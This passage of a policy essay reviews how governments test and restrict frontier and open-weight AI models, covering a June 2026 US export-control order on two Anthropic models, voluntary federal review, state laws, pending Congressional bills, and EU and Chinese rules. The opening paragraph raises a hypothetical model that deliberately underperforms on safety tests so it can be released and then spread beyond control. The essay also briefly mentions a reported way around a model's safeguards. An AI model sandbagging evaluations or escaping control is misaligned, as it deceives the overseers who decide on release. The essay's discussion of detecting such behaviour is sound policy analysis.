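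Tests can also miss a danger if a model deliberately does badly on them. In the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate, one participant worried that a model could do this on its developer's tests, appear safe enough to publish, and then spread beyond anyone's control. Evaluators can't detect this from a model's answers alone, so a testing law should let them examine how the model was trained and retrain it themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

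### The American order of June 2026

The US government has already restricted frontier models by order, though those models were closed. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government early access to new models. The order expressly disclaimed any intention to require a licence for releasing them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for the release of two Anthropic models.

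The letter of 12 June barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The two sides describe the danger differently. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that an American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public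 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

If Anthropic's account is right, the order failed the second condition. It probably failed the third either way, because Anthropic hosted both models and could repair their safeguards. The order also did serious harm by cutting off the people who were using the models to defend software. Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow fault would stop nearly all new releases. Still, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, transparent process set out in law.

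The legal basis was weak too. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

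On 26 June Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

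The same power would be even harder to use against an open-weight model. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, this exemption might have protected even Anthropic's closed models. It would probably fit published weights better. To stop an open release this way, the government would have to act before the developer posted the weights.

### Current rules in the United States, Europe and China

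American policy on open-weight models used to be mainly to monitor them. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. Open-weight models were far weaker then, so that conclusion is little help in judging the models of late 2026.

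Federal review before release is still voluntary, although it has grown. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test new models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Desmarais, 2026). The June executive order added classified tests run by the NSA, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Under the framework that followed in August, developers can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define what counts as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk.

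That framework leaves out open-weight models, although they need review before release more than closed models do. The developer of a closed model can still change the service after a late warning, but a review of an open-weight model is useful only before release.

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed further voluntary commitments on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open weights signed.

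California's SB 53 is binding, but it regulates what developers disclose. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state laws with international rules.

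Three bills in Congress would go much further and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before every covered release |
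| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

None is law yet. The SAFE AI Act fits the six conditions best, since it would combine direct testing with a power to block particular models, though its safety standards would need to account for what a release adds. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, when open-weight models may have matched the closed models of late 2026 for about a year. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, and after June it is reasonable to want the Secretary to have to state the evidence for using them and to want a right of appeal.

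European law already covers open and closed models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and such a model loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, lists biological weapons among the risks to assess. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The Act also gives the European Commission power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. Withdrawal would work on a hosted model, but the Commission's power to restrict an open-weight model is useful only if it acts before the weights are published.

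China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also apply to both kinds of model. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. An American testing law wouldn't stop attackers from downloading an untested Chinese model, so China's decision currently matters most for the strongest open-weight models.
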